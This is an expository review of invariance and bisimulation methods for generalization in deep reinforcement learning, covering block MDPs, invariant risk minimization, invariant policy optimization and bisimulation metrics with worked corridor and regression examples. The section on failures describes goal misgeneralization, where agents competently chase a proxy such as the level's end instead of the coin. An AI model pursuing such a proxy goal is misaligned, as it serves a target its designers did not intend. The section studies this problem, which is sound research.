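# Invariance and bisimulation representations for generalization in deep reinforcement learning

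## The problem: agents that rely on the wrong features

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning the agent is a neural network, and often its only input is the pixels on a screen. Such agents have beaten human scores on every game in the standard Atari collection. But a new background, a rearranged level or an opponent that behaves differently can make much of what an agent learned useless, often because the network relied on features that went along with reward in training and later stopped doing so. Several research programmes try to prevent this by controlling which features the network computes, though they differ in which features they aim to keep.

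In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the game's code moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The opponent's paddle therefore shows roughly where the ball is. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents can learn to position their own paddle using the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Maps of the image regions that matter to the network do not reveal this, since they highlight the ball and both paddles, but changing the game does. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built a version in which the opponent stands still whenever the ball travels towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a person, but agents do worse.

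The same group altered 15 Atari games and tested people and agents on them. People scored higher on 13 of the altered games, while IMPALA, the most robust pixel-based agent, lost more than half its performance on 10. The researchers had picked variations on which most agents did badly, so the agents' results are weak evidence of how common the problem is. But people's higher scores make it hard to argue that the altered games were simply more difficult.

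### The terms

An agent acts in steps. At step t it receives an observation xₜ, such as an image, chooses an action aₜ and gets a number back, the reward rₜ. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action for each observation. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Many agents learn a policy and a value estimate together.

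The encoder, written φ, sits between the image and both of these. It turns an observation into a short list of numbers, called its features or representation. The agents that Stone, Ramirez and colleagues tested in *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) reduce each image to 50 numbers. If φ gives two images the same features, the policy has to treat them the same, which helps when the images differ only in irrelevant details but hurts when they require different actions. Too much information in the features slows learning, as Echchahed and Castro point out in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and too little prevents the agent from learning the best policy.

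### Wallpaper and hidden states

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot washing dishes in a kitchen. Changing the wallpaper changes every pixel behind the sink but not the robot's task. The block Markov decision process, or block MDP, formalizes this situation.

In a Markov decision process the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In a block MDP the agent never sees that state. It sees an observation that the state produces. The parts are:

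- a set of hidden states z and a set of actions a
- the dynamics p(z′ | z, a), the probability that z′ follows z after action a
- the reward R(z, a)
- the emission rule q(x | z), the probability that state z produces observation x

The definition's last assumption is that two different hidden states never produce the same observation. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one per hidden state, and a perfect decoder q⁻¹ exists that recovers the state from the image. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) named the model in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. They were studying exploration, so they left out the reward. The form above, which includes the reward, follows *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* by Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025).

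The block assumption, that a single observation is enough to identify the state, is strict. A still picture of a swinging pole does not show how fast the pole is moving, so designers often give an agent several frames at once. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption and treats the whole history of observations and actions as the state.

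To study generalization, Zhang and colleagues extend the block MDP to a family of environments. Each environment e has its own emission rule qₑ, so the wallpaper or lighting may differ, but the hidden states, dynamics and reward stay the same. An encoder that recovered z in every environment would let one policy work in all of them.

Backgrounds often move, though, and their movement has a pattern. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, picture an agent walking beside a pond. Ducks swim past, ripples spread, the light changes. None of it depends on the agent and none of it matters to the task, but all of it is predictable to some degree, so a network that tries to predict the next image will spend effort on ducks. Their exogenous block MDP splits the hidden state in two, z = (s, ξ), where s is the part the agent can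 affect and ξ is the noise. The two parts evolve separately:

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ)

The reward depends only on s and a. The ideal encoder, φ*, decodes the image into z and then discards ξ. For example, 100 positions on the path and 1,000 arrangements of ducks give 100,000 hidden states, but a learner only needs to tell apart 100 groups of them, one for each position.

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) notes that the split into s and ξ need not be unique, so it looks for a split with as few states s as possible. In an exogenous block MDP, the noise must be completely independent of the agent. Zhang and colleagues also consider a looser version, in which the noise may depend on s in a way that differs between environments. This dependence produces misleading correlations. For example, if the wallpaper in one kitchen turns blue whenever the robot nears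 the sink, blue predicts reward only in that kitchen.

### A corridor with a coin

In a toy example, five cells stand in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3 and can step left or right; a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Entering the one cell that holds a coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. The wallpaper behind the cells changes its pattern from step to step, by a rule specific to each environment. The pattern affects neither movement nor reward. The agent sees an image of the whole scene, including itself, the coin and the wallpaper.

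In training, the coin is always in cell 5. In a test, the wallpaper, the coin's position, or both can change. Starting in the middle matters because an agent that started in cell 1 and only walked right would reach the coin wherever it was, and its score would not show what it had learned.

### Three failures that look alike

All of the failures below lower an agent's score in new situations, and researchers have often lumped them together as poor generalization.

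Distraction occurs when irrelevant noise disturbs the agent's features. In the corridor, new wallpaper would be enough to make the agent dither. Stone and colleagues took agents that scored well on plain backgrounds and blended in unfamiliar video. Even the best agents lost half their score when the video made up less than a tenth of the blended image. Distraction can also cause harm during training by using up the network's capacity. Freed and colleagues describe a driving agent whose network reproduces the leaves on the trees as faithfully as the traffic lights. Luo and colleagues rightly object that much earlier work conflated these two problems, although coping with noise that stays the same from training to test differs from coping with a new kind of noise.

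An agent that memorizes its training levels can fail on new ones. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen and colleagues trained agents on a single level of a Zelda-like game. The agents scored close to the maximum on that level and often below random play on others. Training on more levels helps, but slowly. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that agents trained on 20,000 random mazes still did clearly worse on new mazes than on the ones they had trained on.

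The usual measure of memorization is the generalization gap, the return on training levels minus the return on unseen ones. A small gap does not show that an agent plays well, since an agent that plays at random everywhere has a gap of zero (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore measures random play on the same levels as a reference point. In the game Heist, longer training raised the return on training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. The return on unseen levels did not change and remained no better than random.

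The remaining failure is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their best-known example, an agent runs skilfully past a relocated coin to the end of the level. In such cases the agent follows a proxy, a feature that coincided with the goal in training. Langosco and colleagues consider this more dangerous than incompetence because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

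A low score alone doesn't show that an agent has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a better test with two additional scores. The first is the agent's score on levels where the goal and the proxy coincide, which checks that it can play at all. The second measures how well it achieves the proxy on levels where the two differ. High scores on both suggest a competent agent with the wrong goal. By that standard, the Pong result is less clear evidence of a misaligned goal than its discoverers suggest. The agents clearly relied on the wrong paddle, but an agent that misjudges the ball without that cue may still be trying to return it.

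### Why one cure is not enough

An encoder that removes the wallpaper from the corridor perfectly and keeps everything else eliminates the distraction, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer "go to the coin" over "go right", since both still earn the same reward in training. Conversely, placing the coin in different cells during training would separate the two goals but wouldn't help an agent that has never seen striped wallpaper.

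Reducing memorization can help cause an agent to pursue a proxy. Langosco and colleagues list a sufficiently varied training environment among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization, because without it the agent learns brittle sequences of moves and is not competent enough to pursue any goal in a new level. Their agents trained on varied levels and became skilled, but they learned the wrong goal because the coin was always at the end of the level. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same argument for agents that plan. A better model of the environment makes an agent more competent, but if the agent's estimate of reward is skewed, the better model only helps it reach the wrong goal more efficiently. Kirk and colleagues suspect that no method improves generalization in every setting, and that gains in some settings may come with losses in others. A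 claim that a method "generalizes better" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what changed between training and test.

### The two test beds

Much of the evidence on distraction comes from the *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a set of tasks in which an agent controls a simulated body, such as a pole on a cart, a cup that must catch a ball, or a two-legged runner called the cheetah. Nearly all tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores run from 0 to 1,000. The original scenes are bare. Stone and colleagues' Distracting Control Suite takes six of the tasks and adds video backgrounds, shifting colours and a moving camera, each with an adjustable strength, while leaving the physics unchanged. A related benchmark has an easy video setting that keeps the ground visible and a hard one that removes it. *StarWM*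 (2026) explains that removing the ground prevents the agent from using a fixed texture to find its bearings. These tasks fit the exogenous block MDP closely. With a looping video, ξ is the frame number, which goes up by one at every step whatever the agent does. The Distracting Control Suite is still in use, and Freed and colleagues tested on it in November 2026.

Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is a set of 16 arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. In every game, the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image and chooses among 15 actions. Agents usually train on a fixed set of levels, 500 on the hard setting or 200 on the easy one, and are tested on unseen levels from the same generator. A new level can change the layout, the textures and the position of every object. Procgen is therefore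 a demanding test of whether an agent has memorized its training levels, but it is poorly suited to finding out why an agent fails. The Distracting Control Suite lets a researcher increase camera movement alone, whereas a new Procgen seed changes many things at once. Kirk and colleagues criticize purely generated benchmarks for this reason. To study proxies, Langosco and colleagues had to modify the games so that the goal and the proxy coincided in training but not in testing.

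### Five positions

The proposals fall into five camps.

- Keep the features that predict reward in the same way in every training environment. This is the invariance programme, which Zhang and colleagues brought to block MDPs.
- Treat two states as the same when they give equal rewards and lead on to equivalent states. This relation is called bisimulation, and Freed and colleagues build on it directly.
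- Keep what the agent can control. Efroni and colleagues, and later *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022), get at this by training a network to work out past actions from observations.
- Leave the training objective alone and train on altered copies of the images, for instance randomly cropped ones. Ordinary training with such data augmentation may be all that is needed.
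- Vary the training levels until the proxy stops paying. On this view the data settle the goal, and special encoders are beside the point.

Researchers disagree partly over what an encoder may learn from. Invariance methods need data from several environments, labeled by environment, while bisimulation methods need reward. Efroni and colleagues object that bisimulation merges all states into one when reward is the same everywhere, so an agent that has not yet found any reward has nothing to guide its exploration. Freed and colleagues object to augmentation because someone must know in advance which changes to an image are harmless.

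Researchers also disagree about whether the methods work as their theory predicts. An invariance penalty might fail to find the causal features. The good results of a bisimulation loss might come from the other losses trained alongside it, a possibility Luo and colleagues set out to test. Methods that cope with video backgrounds might not cope with Procgen, where the layout itself changes. The hardest disagreement, illustrated by the coin in cell 5, is over whether any choice of features can separate a goal from its proxy when the two coincide in every situation the agent has met, or whether only different training data can.

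## Position one: keep what predicts reward in every environment

The invariance programme takes its central idea from statistics. A barometer's needle predicts rain about as well as air pressure does. If somebody moves the needle by hand, it no longer predicts rain, but air pressure still does, because pressure helps cause rain and the needle only responds to pressure. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this difference into a method for finding causes.

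If a change to a system doesn't affect the process that produces a target y from its direct causes, y still depends on those causes exactly as before. Its relation to other variables may shift, because that relation also depends on the parts that changed. So if a set of variables relates to y differently in two environments, and nobody interfered with y itself, the set can't be the complete set of y's direct causes. A set with a stable relation to y may not be the complete set either, since the relation may be stable only because no environment disturbed it. Peters and colleagues need to know which environment the data came from, but not what changed between environments.

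### Two predictors, two environments

A small example, adapted from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues' *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), shows why ordinary training misses this. There are two environments, A and B, and two variables from which to predict y:

- x₁ has variance 1
- y = x₁ + noise of variance 1
- x₂ = y + noise, with variance 0.1 in A and 1 in B

Here x₁ is a cause of y and x₂ is an effect. Fitting a straight line from each variable to y gives these slopes and mean squared errors:

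| Predictor | Slope in A | Slope in B | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.095 | 0.67 |

The slope for x₂ is the variance of y, which is 2, divided by the variance of x₂, which is 2 plus the variance of its added noise. The slope is therefore 2/2.1 in A and 2/3 in B.

Since x₂ has the smaller error in both environments, pooled training gives it more weight. With equal amounts of data from A and B, the best pooled rule using both variables puts a weight of 0.65 on x₂ and 0.35 on x₁, and its average error is 0.35. If the noise in x₂ has variance 10 in a new environment, the pooled rule's error rises to 4.3, while a rule that uses x₁ alone still has an error of 1. The slope on x₂ changed from 0.95 to 0.67 between the training environments, which was evidence that x₂ might be unreliable in a new one, but pooling the data discards that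 evidence.

### Testing every set of variables

Invariant causal prediction, a method from Peters and colleagues, fits y in each environment using every possible set of predictors and tests whether the coefficients and leftover errors match across environments. It reports only the variables that belong to every set that passes. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for instance, the activity of one gene varied more after the knockouts than before. Once the researchers accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene passed the test as a possible cause.

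If each test has a 5% error rate, then with at least 95% probability every variable the method reports is a real cause. This is because the true set of causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, no variable outside it can belong to every passing set.

This guarantee makes the method very conservative. In the example, x₂ fails on its own, and x₁ and x₂ together fail because the best weights on the pair differ between A and B. The variable x₁ passes, but so does the empty set, since y has the same distribution in both environments. No variable belongs to every passing set, so the method returns nothing. Changing the noise in x₂ was enough to rule out x₂ but not to identify x₁. A third environment in which x₁ had variance 4 would raise the variance of y from 2 to 5. The empty set would then fail, and the method would return x₁. Peters and colleagues proved that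 in linear models with Gaussian noise, separate interventions on every variable other than y are enough to identify all the causes of y.

The number of sets doubles with each added variable, so twenty variables give about a million sets, and an image has thousands of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues add that causation holds between the things the camera captured, not between pixels.

### Invariant risk minimization

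Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learn features instead of choosing among given variables. They look for an encoder φ such that a single predictor w, placed on top of the features, is the best possible one in every training environment at once. With Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the objective is:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ φ) over φ and w

subject to: for every training environment e, no other predictor on top of φ has a lower Rₑ than w

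The objective has two levels because each constraint is itself an optimization problem. If φ keeps only x₁, then w = 1 is best in both A and B, and the constraint holds. If φ keeps only x₂, the best w is 0.95 in A and 0.67 in B, so no single w is best in both. An encoder that keeps nothing also satisfies the constraint, but its error is 2, so the objective selects x₁. Invariant causal prediction selected neither variable on the same data. Invariant risk minimization selects one because it looks for the most accurate invariant rule, but it lacks the 95% guarantee.

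Solving a problem with another problem inside each constraint is hard for a neural network, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty. They let φ output the prediction directly, multiply it by a number w fixed at 1, and measure whether changing w slightly would reduce the error in each environment:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The weight λ sets how much invariance matters compared with accuracy. The best pooled rule that uses x₂ alone predicts 0.78 · x₂. Increasing w would lower its error in A (slope −0.55) and raise it in B (slope +0.55). The slopes add up to zero, which is why pooled training settles there, but their squares don't cancel, so the rule has a penalty of about 0.31 in each environment. The only linear rules in x₁ and x₂ with no penalty in either environment are y = x₁ and the rule that always predicts zero.

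The researchers arrived at this form after first trying the distance between w and the best predictor for each environment. If φ retains any trace of x₂, the best predictor can scale it back up to full size, so this distance jumps at the point where x₂ disappears. They removed the jump by instead measuring how far w is from satisfying the equations for a best fit. They fix w at 1 because otherwise the network could shrink φ and enlarge w in proportion, which reduces the penalty without changing any prediction.

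The strongest argument for this approach is that it can extrapolate. In the original version of the example, the noise in x₁ and in y has variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Minimizing the worst error over the training environments gives a rule that works for variances between 10 and 20, while the invariant rule works for any variance. Invariant causal prediction would reject x₁ here because the remaining error changes with the noise in y. Invariant risk minimization can keep x₁ because it only requires the best prediction to stay the same. On handwritten digits whose colours matched the labels in training but mostly contradicted them in testing, invariant risk minimization reached 66.9% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for pooled training.

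The method requires the misleading relation to vary among the training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method to text, deliberately builds training sets in which it does. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee covers linear models and requires more environments as the number of dimensions grows. They could not prove a nonlinear version, and Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski soon proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that the method can fail badly in the nonlinear case. A popular alternative penalizes differences between the environments' errors instead of differences between their slopes. In the example, it would also favour x₁, whose errors are equal across environments. Cheng et al. describe this alternative as more stable in practice in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026).

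### The ancestors of the reward

Zhang and colleagues brought these ideas to reinforcement learning, where the natural target to predict is the reward. To predict the return, an agent must keep all of the reward's ancestors, meaning its direct causes, the causes of those causes, and so on. In the cart-pole task, for example, a cart has to keep a pole upright. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but to predict the return, the agent also needs to know how fast both are moving.

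For their main theorem, Zhang and colleagues assume a block MDP and add conditions that make it a causal problem:

- The observation consists of separate variables, and some of them make up the hidden state.
- The variables at one step affect only the reward at that step and the variables at the next step.
- Each environment comes from an intervention on a single variable, and that variable is not an ancestor of the reward.

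The theorem is that keeping only the ancestors gives a valid abstraction in every environment. Grouping observations that have the same ancestor values produces a bisimulation. The proof uses the fact that anything that affects an ancestor is itself an ancestor. The ancestors' next values therefore depend only on their present values and the action, and no environment changes that process.

The theorem identifies a good set of features, but the training data may not be enough to find it. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample in which an irrelevant variable has the same value in every training environment. An abstraction that keeps this variable works perfectly in training but can fail when a test environment changes it. These methods can't test whether a variable matters if it never changes in training, like the position of the coin in the corridor.

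When the variables are available and the relations are linear, an algorithm can find the reward's ancestors one generation at a time. It runs invariant causal prediction on the reward to get its direct causes, then on each of those causes, and stops when no new variables appear. Under the same conditions on the interventions as in Peters and colleagues' theorem, it finds the right set with high probability. Each run can produce false causes, so with n variables the algorithm divides the permitted error rate by n. Like invariant causal prediction, its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, which rules it out for images.

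### The version for images

For images, Zhang and colleagues train several networks together. A shared encoder φ is meant to extract the part of the scene that matters for the reward, and a separate encoder ψₑ for each environment extracts the rest. The training objective has three terms:

reconstruction error + α_R · reward error − α_C · H(C(φ(x)))

The reconstruction error measures how much the predicted next image differs from the real one. One dynamics model, shared by all environments, predicts the next value of φ, and another, specific to each environment, predicts the next value of ψₑ. A decoder turns the two predictions into an image. ψₑ can therefore encode background details, such as the colour of the wall, while φ encodes the robot.

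The reward error measures how well a shared model predicts reward from the features before and after an action. Minimizing it keeps φ from discarding information that matters to the task.

The last term prevents φ from also encoding the background, which the other two terms allow. It uses a classifier C that learns to predict the environment from φ, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. H is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. With two environments, H is highest when C assigns each a probability of one half.

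The causal argument concerns the relation between features and target, but the classifier detects any difference in the features' distribution across environments. This happens to work for environments A and B, since x₁ has the same distribution in both and x₂ does not. The third environment, in which x₁ has variance 4, was needed for invariant causal prediction to identify x₁ as a cause. But if it is added here, the classifier could use x₁ to recognize the environment, so training would push the encoder to discard x₁, even though its slope is still 1. Arjovsky and colleagues raise this objection to methods that match feature distributions in general.

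Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the values computed from learned features can be from the true ones:

value error ≤ (worst reward error + γ · L · worst dynamics error) / (1 − γ)

L measures how sharply values change as the features change. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the errors by 100. The worst case covers all observations, including those from environments the agent has never encountered. The bound therefore shows how errors accumulate but does not guarantee that they will be small in a new environment.

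### What Zhang and colleagues tested

The simplest experiment has three variables. At each step, x₁ and x₂ keep their values plus some noise, while x₃ becomes a noisy copy of the previous x₂. The noise differs across the three training environments. The linear algorithm, whose assumptions hold exactly here, correctly kept x₁ and x₂, and a predictor built on them had no generalization error when the researchers set x₃ to new values. An ordinary least-squares predictor put some weight on x₃, so its error could grow without limit.

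The image experiment uses the cheetah from the DeepMind Control Suite. Zhang and colleagues trained on two randomly chosen background colours and measured the learned model's prediction error on two others. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), the doctoral thesis of co-author Clare Lyle, describes the same set-up. Over ten runs, the full method had the lowest error. Pooled training on both colours did worse, and the full method trained on a single colour could not distinguish the stable parts of the scene from the rest. The gradient penalty from invariant risk minimization started with a much higher error that fell only slowly, and the researchers found it "very brittle to tune in practice". Its poor result may therefore be partly due to tuning, but the experiment still supports only the classifier-based method, not the penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues derived.

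In a variation with moving viewpoints, an imitator learned to copy the actions of an expert that could read the cheetah's joint positions. The imitator saw the cheetah from two camera angles in training and a third in testing. Its error on the new angle grew during training with every method, but more slowly with Zhang and colleagues' method.

Neither of these experiments trained an agent by reinforcement learning. The one experiment that did used cart-pole, with physical measurements instead of images as input. Zhang and colleagues added a misleading input, a copy of one measurement multiplied by 1 in the first training environment, by 2 in the second and by 3 in the test. They also added a little noise to the original measurement, so the copy was more accurate, like x₂ in the example above. Over ten runs, their method had a much smaller generalization gap than either pooled training or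 the gradient penalty. Pooled training failed even without the added noise. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to disregard a misleading input whose scale varies between environments, but the task had only a handful of inputs, and the researchers had added the misleading one themselves.

### A game between policies

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes how other researchers have since applied invariance to imitation learning and to models of an environment's dynamics. In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) apply the invariance condition directly to the policy, without predicting rewards or images. They seek a representation on which one policy is optimal in every training environment. They argue that finding the causes of successful actions may be much simpler than modelling everything that affects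 the reward.

To find such a policy, they set up a game in which each training environment has its own policy and the agent acts on the average of these policies. They update the policies in turn, each to raise the agent's return in its own environment while the others stay fixed. The game is in equilibrium when changing any one policy alone cannot raise the return in its environment.

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) proved in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* that, for prediction problems, the equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant predictors, which is the reason for playing it. The main step of the proof is that if the class of allowed functions is closed under addition and scaling, each player can turn the average into any function in the class by changing only its own contribution. If no player can improve its result, the average must therefore already be optimal in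 every environment.

Sonar and colleagues mostly fix φ to the identity, so the policies receive the raw observation. They reason that a policy can learn to ignore colour just as well as an encoder can, and found no significant benefit from updating φ. This weakens the link with invariance considerably. With the identity, the equilibrium condition requires only that the policy be optimal in each training environment. A pooled policy that did perfectly on red and green keys would satisfy it too, whatever it did with a grey one. Any advantage then has to come from the way training proceeds. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the identity can be enough, but they assume that the representation is invertible and so discards nothing. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the aim is to discard x₂. If both players there can use both variables, A pushes the average weight on x₂ towards 0.91, B pushes it back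 towards 0.5, and the game never settles. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the method as one that explicitly constructs invariant representations, which overstates what the version that Sonar and colleagues mostly used does.

Their clearest results come from a linear control problem with a 20-dimensional state. The agent observes the state and 1,000 distracting measurements that also depend on the state, but differently in each environment. The scores below are costs in a new environment, so lower is better. A controller given the true state scores 32.1.

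| Training environments | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, one layer | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Pooled training, two layers | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| Invariant Policy Optimization, φ fixed | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| Invariant Policy Optimization, φ learned | 71.3 | 53.9 | 45.3 |

The game beats pooled training throughout the table, and learning φ helps noticeably when there are only two environments. But the game's advantage depends on the number of distracting measurements. With 100 of them and five environments, the two-layer pooled policy did best, at 36.3 (lower is better), compared with 38.5 for the game with φ learned and 42.5 with φ fixed.

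In a second experiment, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It trained on 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green, and was then tested with grey keys. Sonar and colleagues compared the game with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, trained on the pooled layouts. Both methods earned an average reward of 0.94 in training. With grey keys, PPO fell to 0.80 and the game to 0.85. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation across PPO's ten runs, which was 0.12. The game's runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.03. But the game also used half of PPO's learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the game.

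In the last experiment, a simulated robot opened doors with a hook. The hinges had friction of 0 or 0.1 in training and between 1.1 and 1.5 in testing. A block MDP with fixed dynamics does not allow this change in physics, but the invariance principle can still apply if the same way of opening the door stays best. Policies trained through the game had a success rate two to four percentage points higher than PPO's at every level of friction, again with large differences between runs. In three of five runs, PPO learned to move the door with the outside of the hook, which works when the hinge turns freely but is less reliable when it is stiff. The policies trained through the game hooked the handle properly in all five runs.

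## Position two: treat states alike when reward and dynamics are alike

Unlike the invariance programme, which looks for features by comparing environments, bisimulation compares states and needs only one environment. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to bisimilar states. In the corridor, cell 2 with striped wallpaper and cell 2 with spotted wallpaper are bisimilar. An encoder built on this relation can therefore discard the wallpaper without anyone labelling the environments or deciding beforehand that wallpaper is irrelevant.

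### From programs to decision processes

The idea comes from concurrency theory, the study of programs that run side by side. Around 1980 Robin Milner and David Park defined two such processes as equivalent if each can match every step the other takes and the resulting processes are also equivalent. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended this to processes with random steps in 1989. In 2003 Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig added rewards so they could shrink a large Markov decision process to a small one, solve the small one, and apply its solution to the original.

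In their version, two states x and y may share a group only if, for every action a:

- R(x, a) = R(y, a)
- P(G | x, a) = P(G | y, a) for every group G

The second condition is circular, since it uses the groups it is meant to define. Their algorithm therefore starts with all states in one group and splits a group only when a condition fails. In the corridor, stepping right from cell 4 earns a reward, so cell 4 splits off. Cell 3 splits off next because stepping right from it leads into the new group, and then cell 2 does for the same reason. The last split separates cell 1 from the end state, where the episode is over. States that differ only in wallpaper stay in the same group throughout.

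The conditions demand exact equality, which makes the relation fragile. If the floor made the agent slip with probability 0.100 in front of one wallpaper and 0.101 in front of the other, the two would no longer be bisimilar, although the difference hardly matters. Probabilities estimated from data almost never agree exactly. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and grows smoothly as they come to differ. They extended it to continuous states in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) and in a longer journal article of 2011. (The 2012 dates belong to the online copies. The two papers date from 2004 and 2005.)

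### The bisimulation metric

The distance between states x and y is the largest value, over all actions a, of

|R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ · W(next states from x, next states from y)

Ferns and colleagues give the two terms adjustable weights. With the weights used here, distances are on the same scale as returns.

W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the Kantorovich or earth mover's distance. Turning one distribution over next states into another requires moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible total of the probability moved times the distance d it travels. Suppose one state leads to cell 4 with probability 0.8 and to cell 3 with probability 0.2, while another leads to each with probability 0.5. The smallest total comes from moving a probability of 0.3 from cell 4 to cell 3. If those cells are 1.9 apart, W is 0.3 × 1.9 = 0.57. When each action has only one possible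 outcome, W is the distance between the two outcomes.

The definition is still circular, because W depends on d. To compute d, one starts with a distance of 0 for every pair, evaluates the right-hand side, and repeats with the results. This converges because of the discount. If two guesses at d differ by at most ε for every pair, their transport costs also differ by at most ε, since the total probability moved is at most 1. The reward terms don't depend on the guess, so after one update the guesses differ by at most γε. Every starting guess therefore converges to the same distances, and with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the initial error at least a hundredfold. The argument fails at γ = 1, the case that *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) addresses.

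What makes the metric useful for reinforcement learning is a bound on values, which Ferns and colleagues proved for the optimal policy:

|V*(x) − V*(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The proof is by induction over the same rounds. The values of two states differ by at most the difference in reward plus γ times the difference in expected next value. If the bound already holds for the next states, the transport cost bounds the difference in expected next value, so the bound also holds for the current states.

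The metric compares states under every action, including clearly bad ones. In 2020 Pablo Samuel Castro proposed a policy-dependent bisimulation metric, which uses only the rewards and transitions that a given policy π produces. Unlike the original metric, it bounds differences in that policy's values. For example, a policy that walks right in front of striped wallpaper and left in front of spotted wallpaper gives the same cell two different values, even though the original distance between the two images is 0. If a policy's actions depend on the wallpaper, the policy-dependent distance therefore does too.

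### Distances in the corridor

This example uses the policy "go right", with γ = 0.9 and the coin in cell 5. Every step has one outcome, so the distance between two states is the difference in their rewards plus 0.9 times the distance between their successors. The end state gives no reward and leads back to itself.

- Cell 4 and the end state: the rewards are 1 and 0, and both lead to the end, so the distance is 1.
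- Cells 3 and 4: the rewards are 0 and 1, and the successors are cell 4 and the end state, so the distance is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.
- Cells 2 and 3: neither earns a reward, and the successors are cells 3 and 4, so the distance is 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71.
- One cell with two wallpapers: the rewards are equal now and at every later step, so the distance is 0.

| Pair | Distance | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|
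| Cell 4 and end | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 3 and end | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cells 3 and 4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Cells 2 and 3 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| Cells 1 and 4 | 1.729 | 0.271 |
| One cell, two wallpapers | 0 | 0 |

The original metric, which takes the maximum over both actions, gives the same numbers here.

The bound holds in every row, but for cells 3 and 4 it is 19 times larger than the difference in value it limits. If two agents start at the same moment, one from each cell, the agent in cell 4 collects the coin at once and the other collects it a step later. Subtracting their values gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the later coin mostly cancels the earlier one. The metric adds up absolute differences, so nothing cancels and the result is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

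States that the metric places close together therefore have similar values and are safe to merge, but states far apart can also have similar values. An encoder trained to reproduce the distances must keep cells 3 and 4 further apart than cell 4 and the end of the episode, even though cells 3 and 4 have nearly the same value and call for the same action. The metric separates states by when reward arrives, and an agent does not need that much information to act well here.

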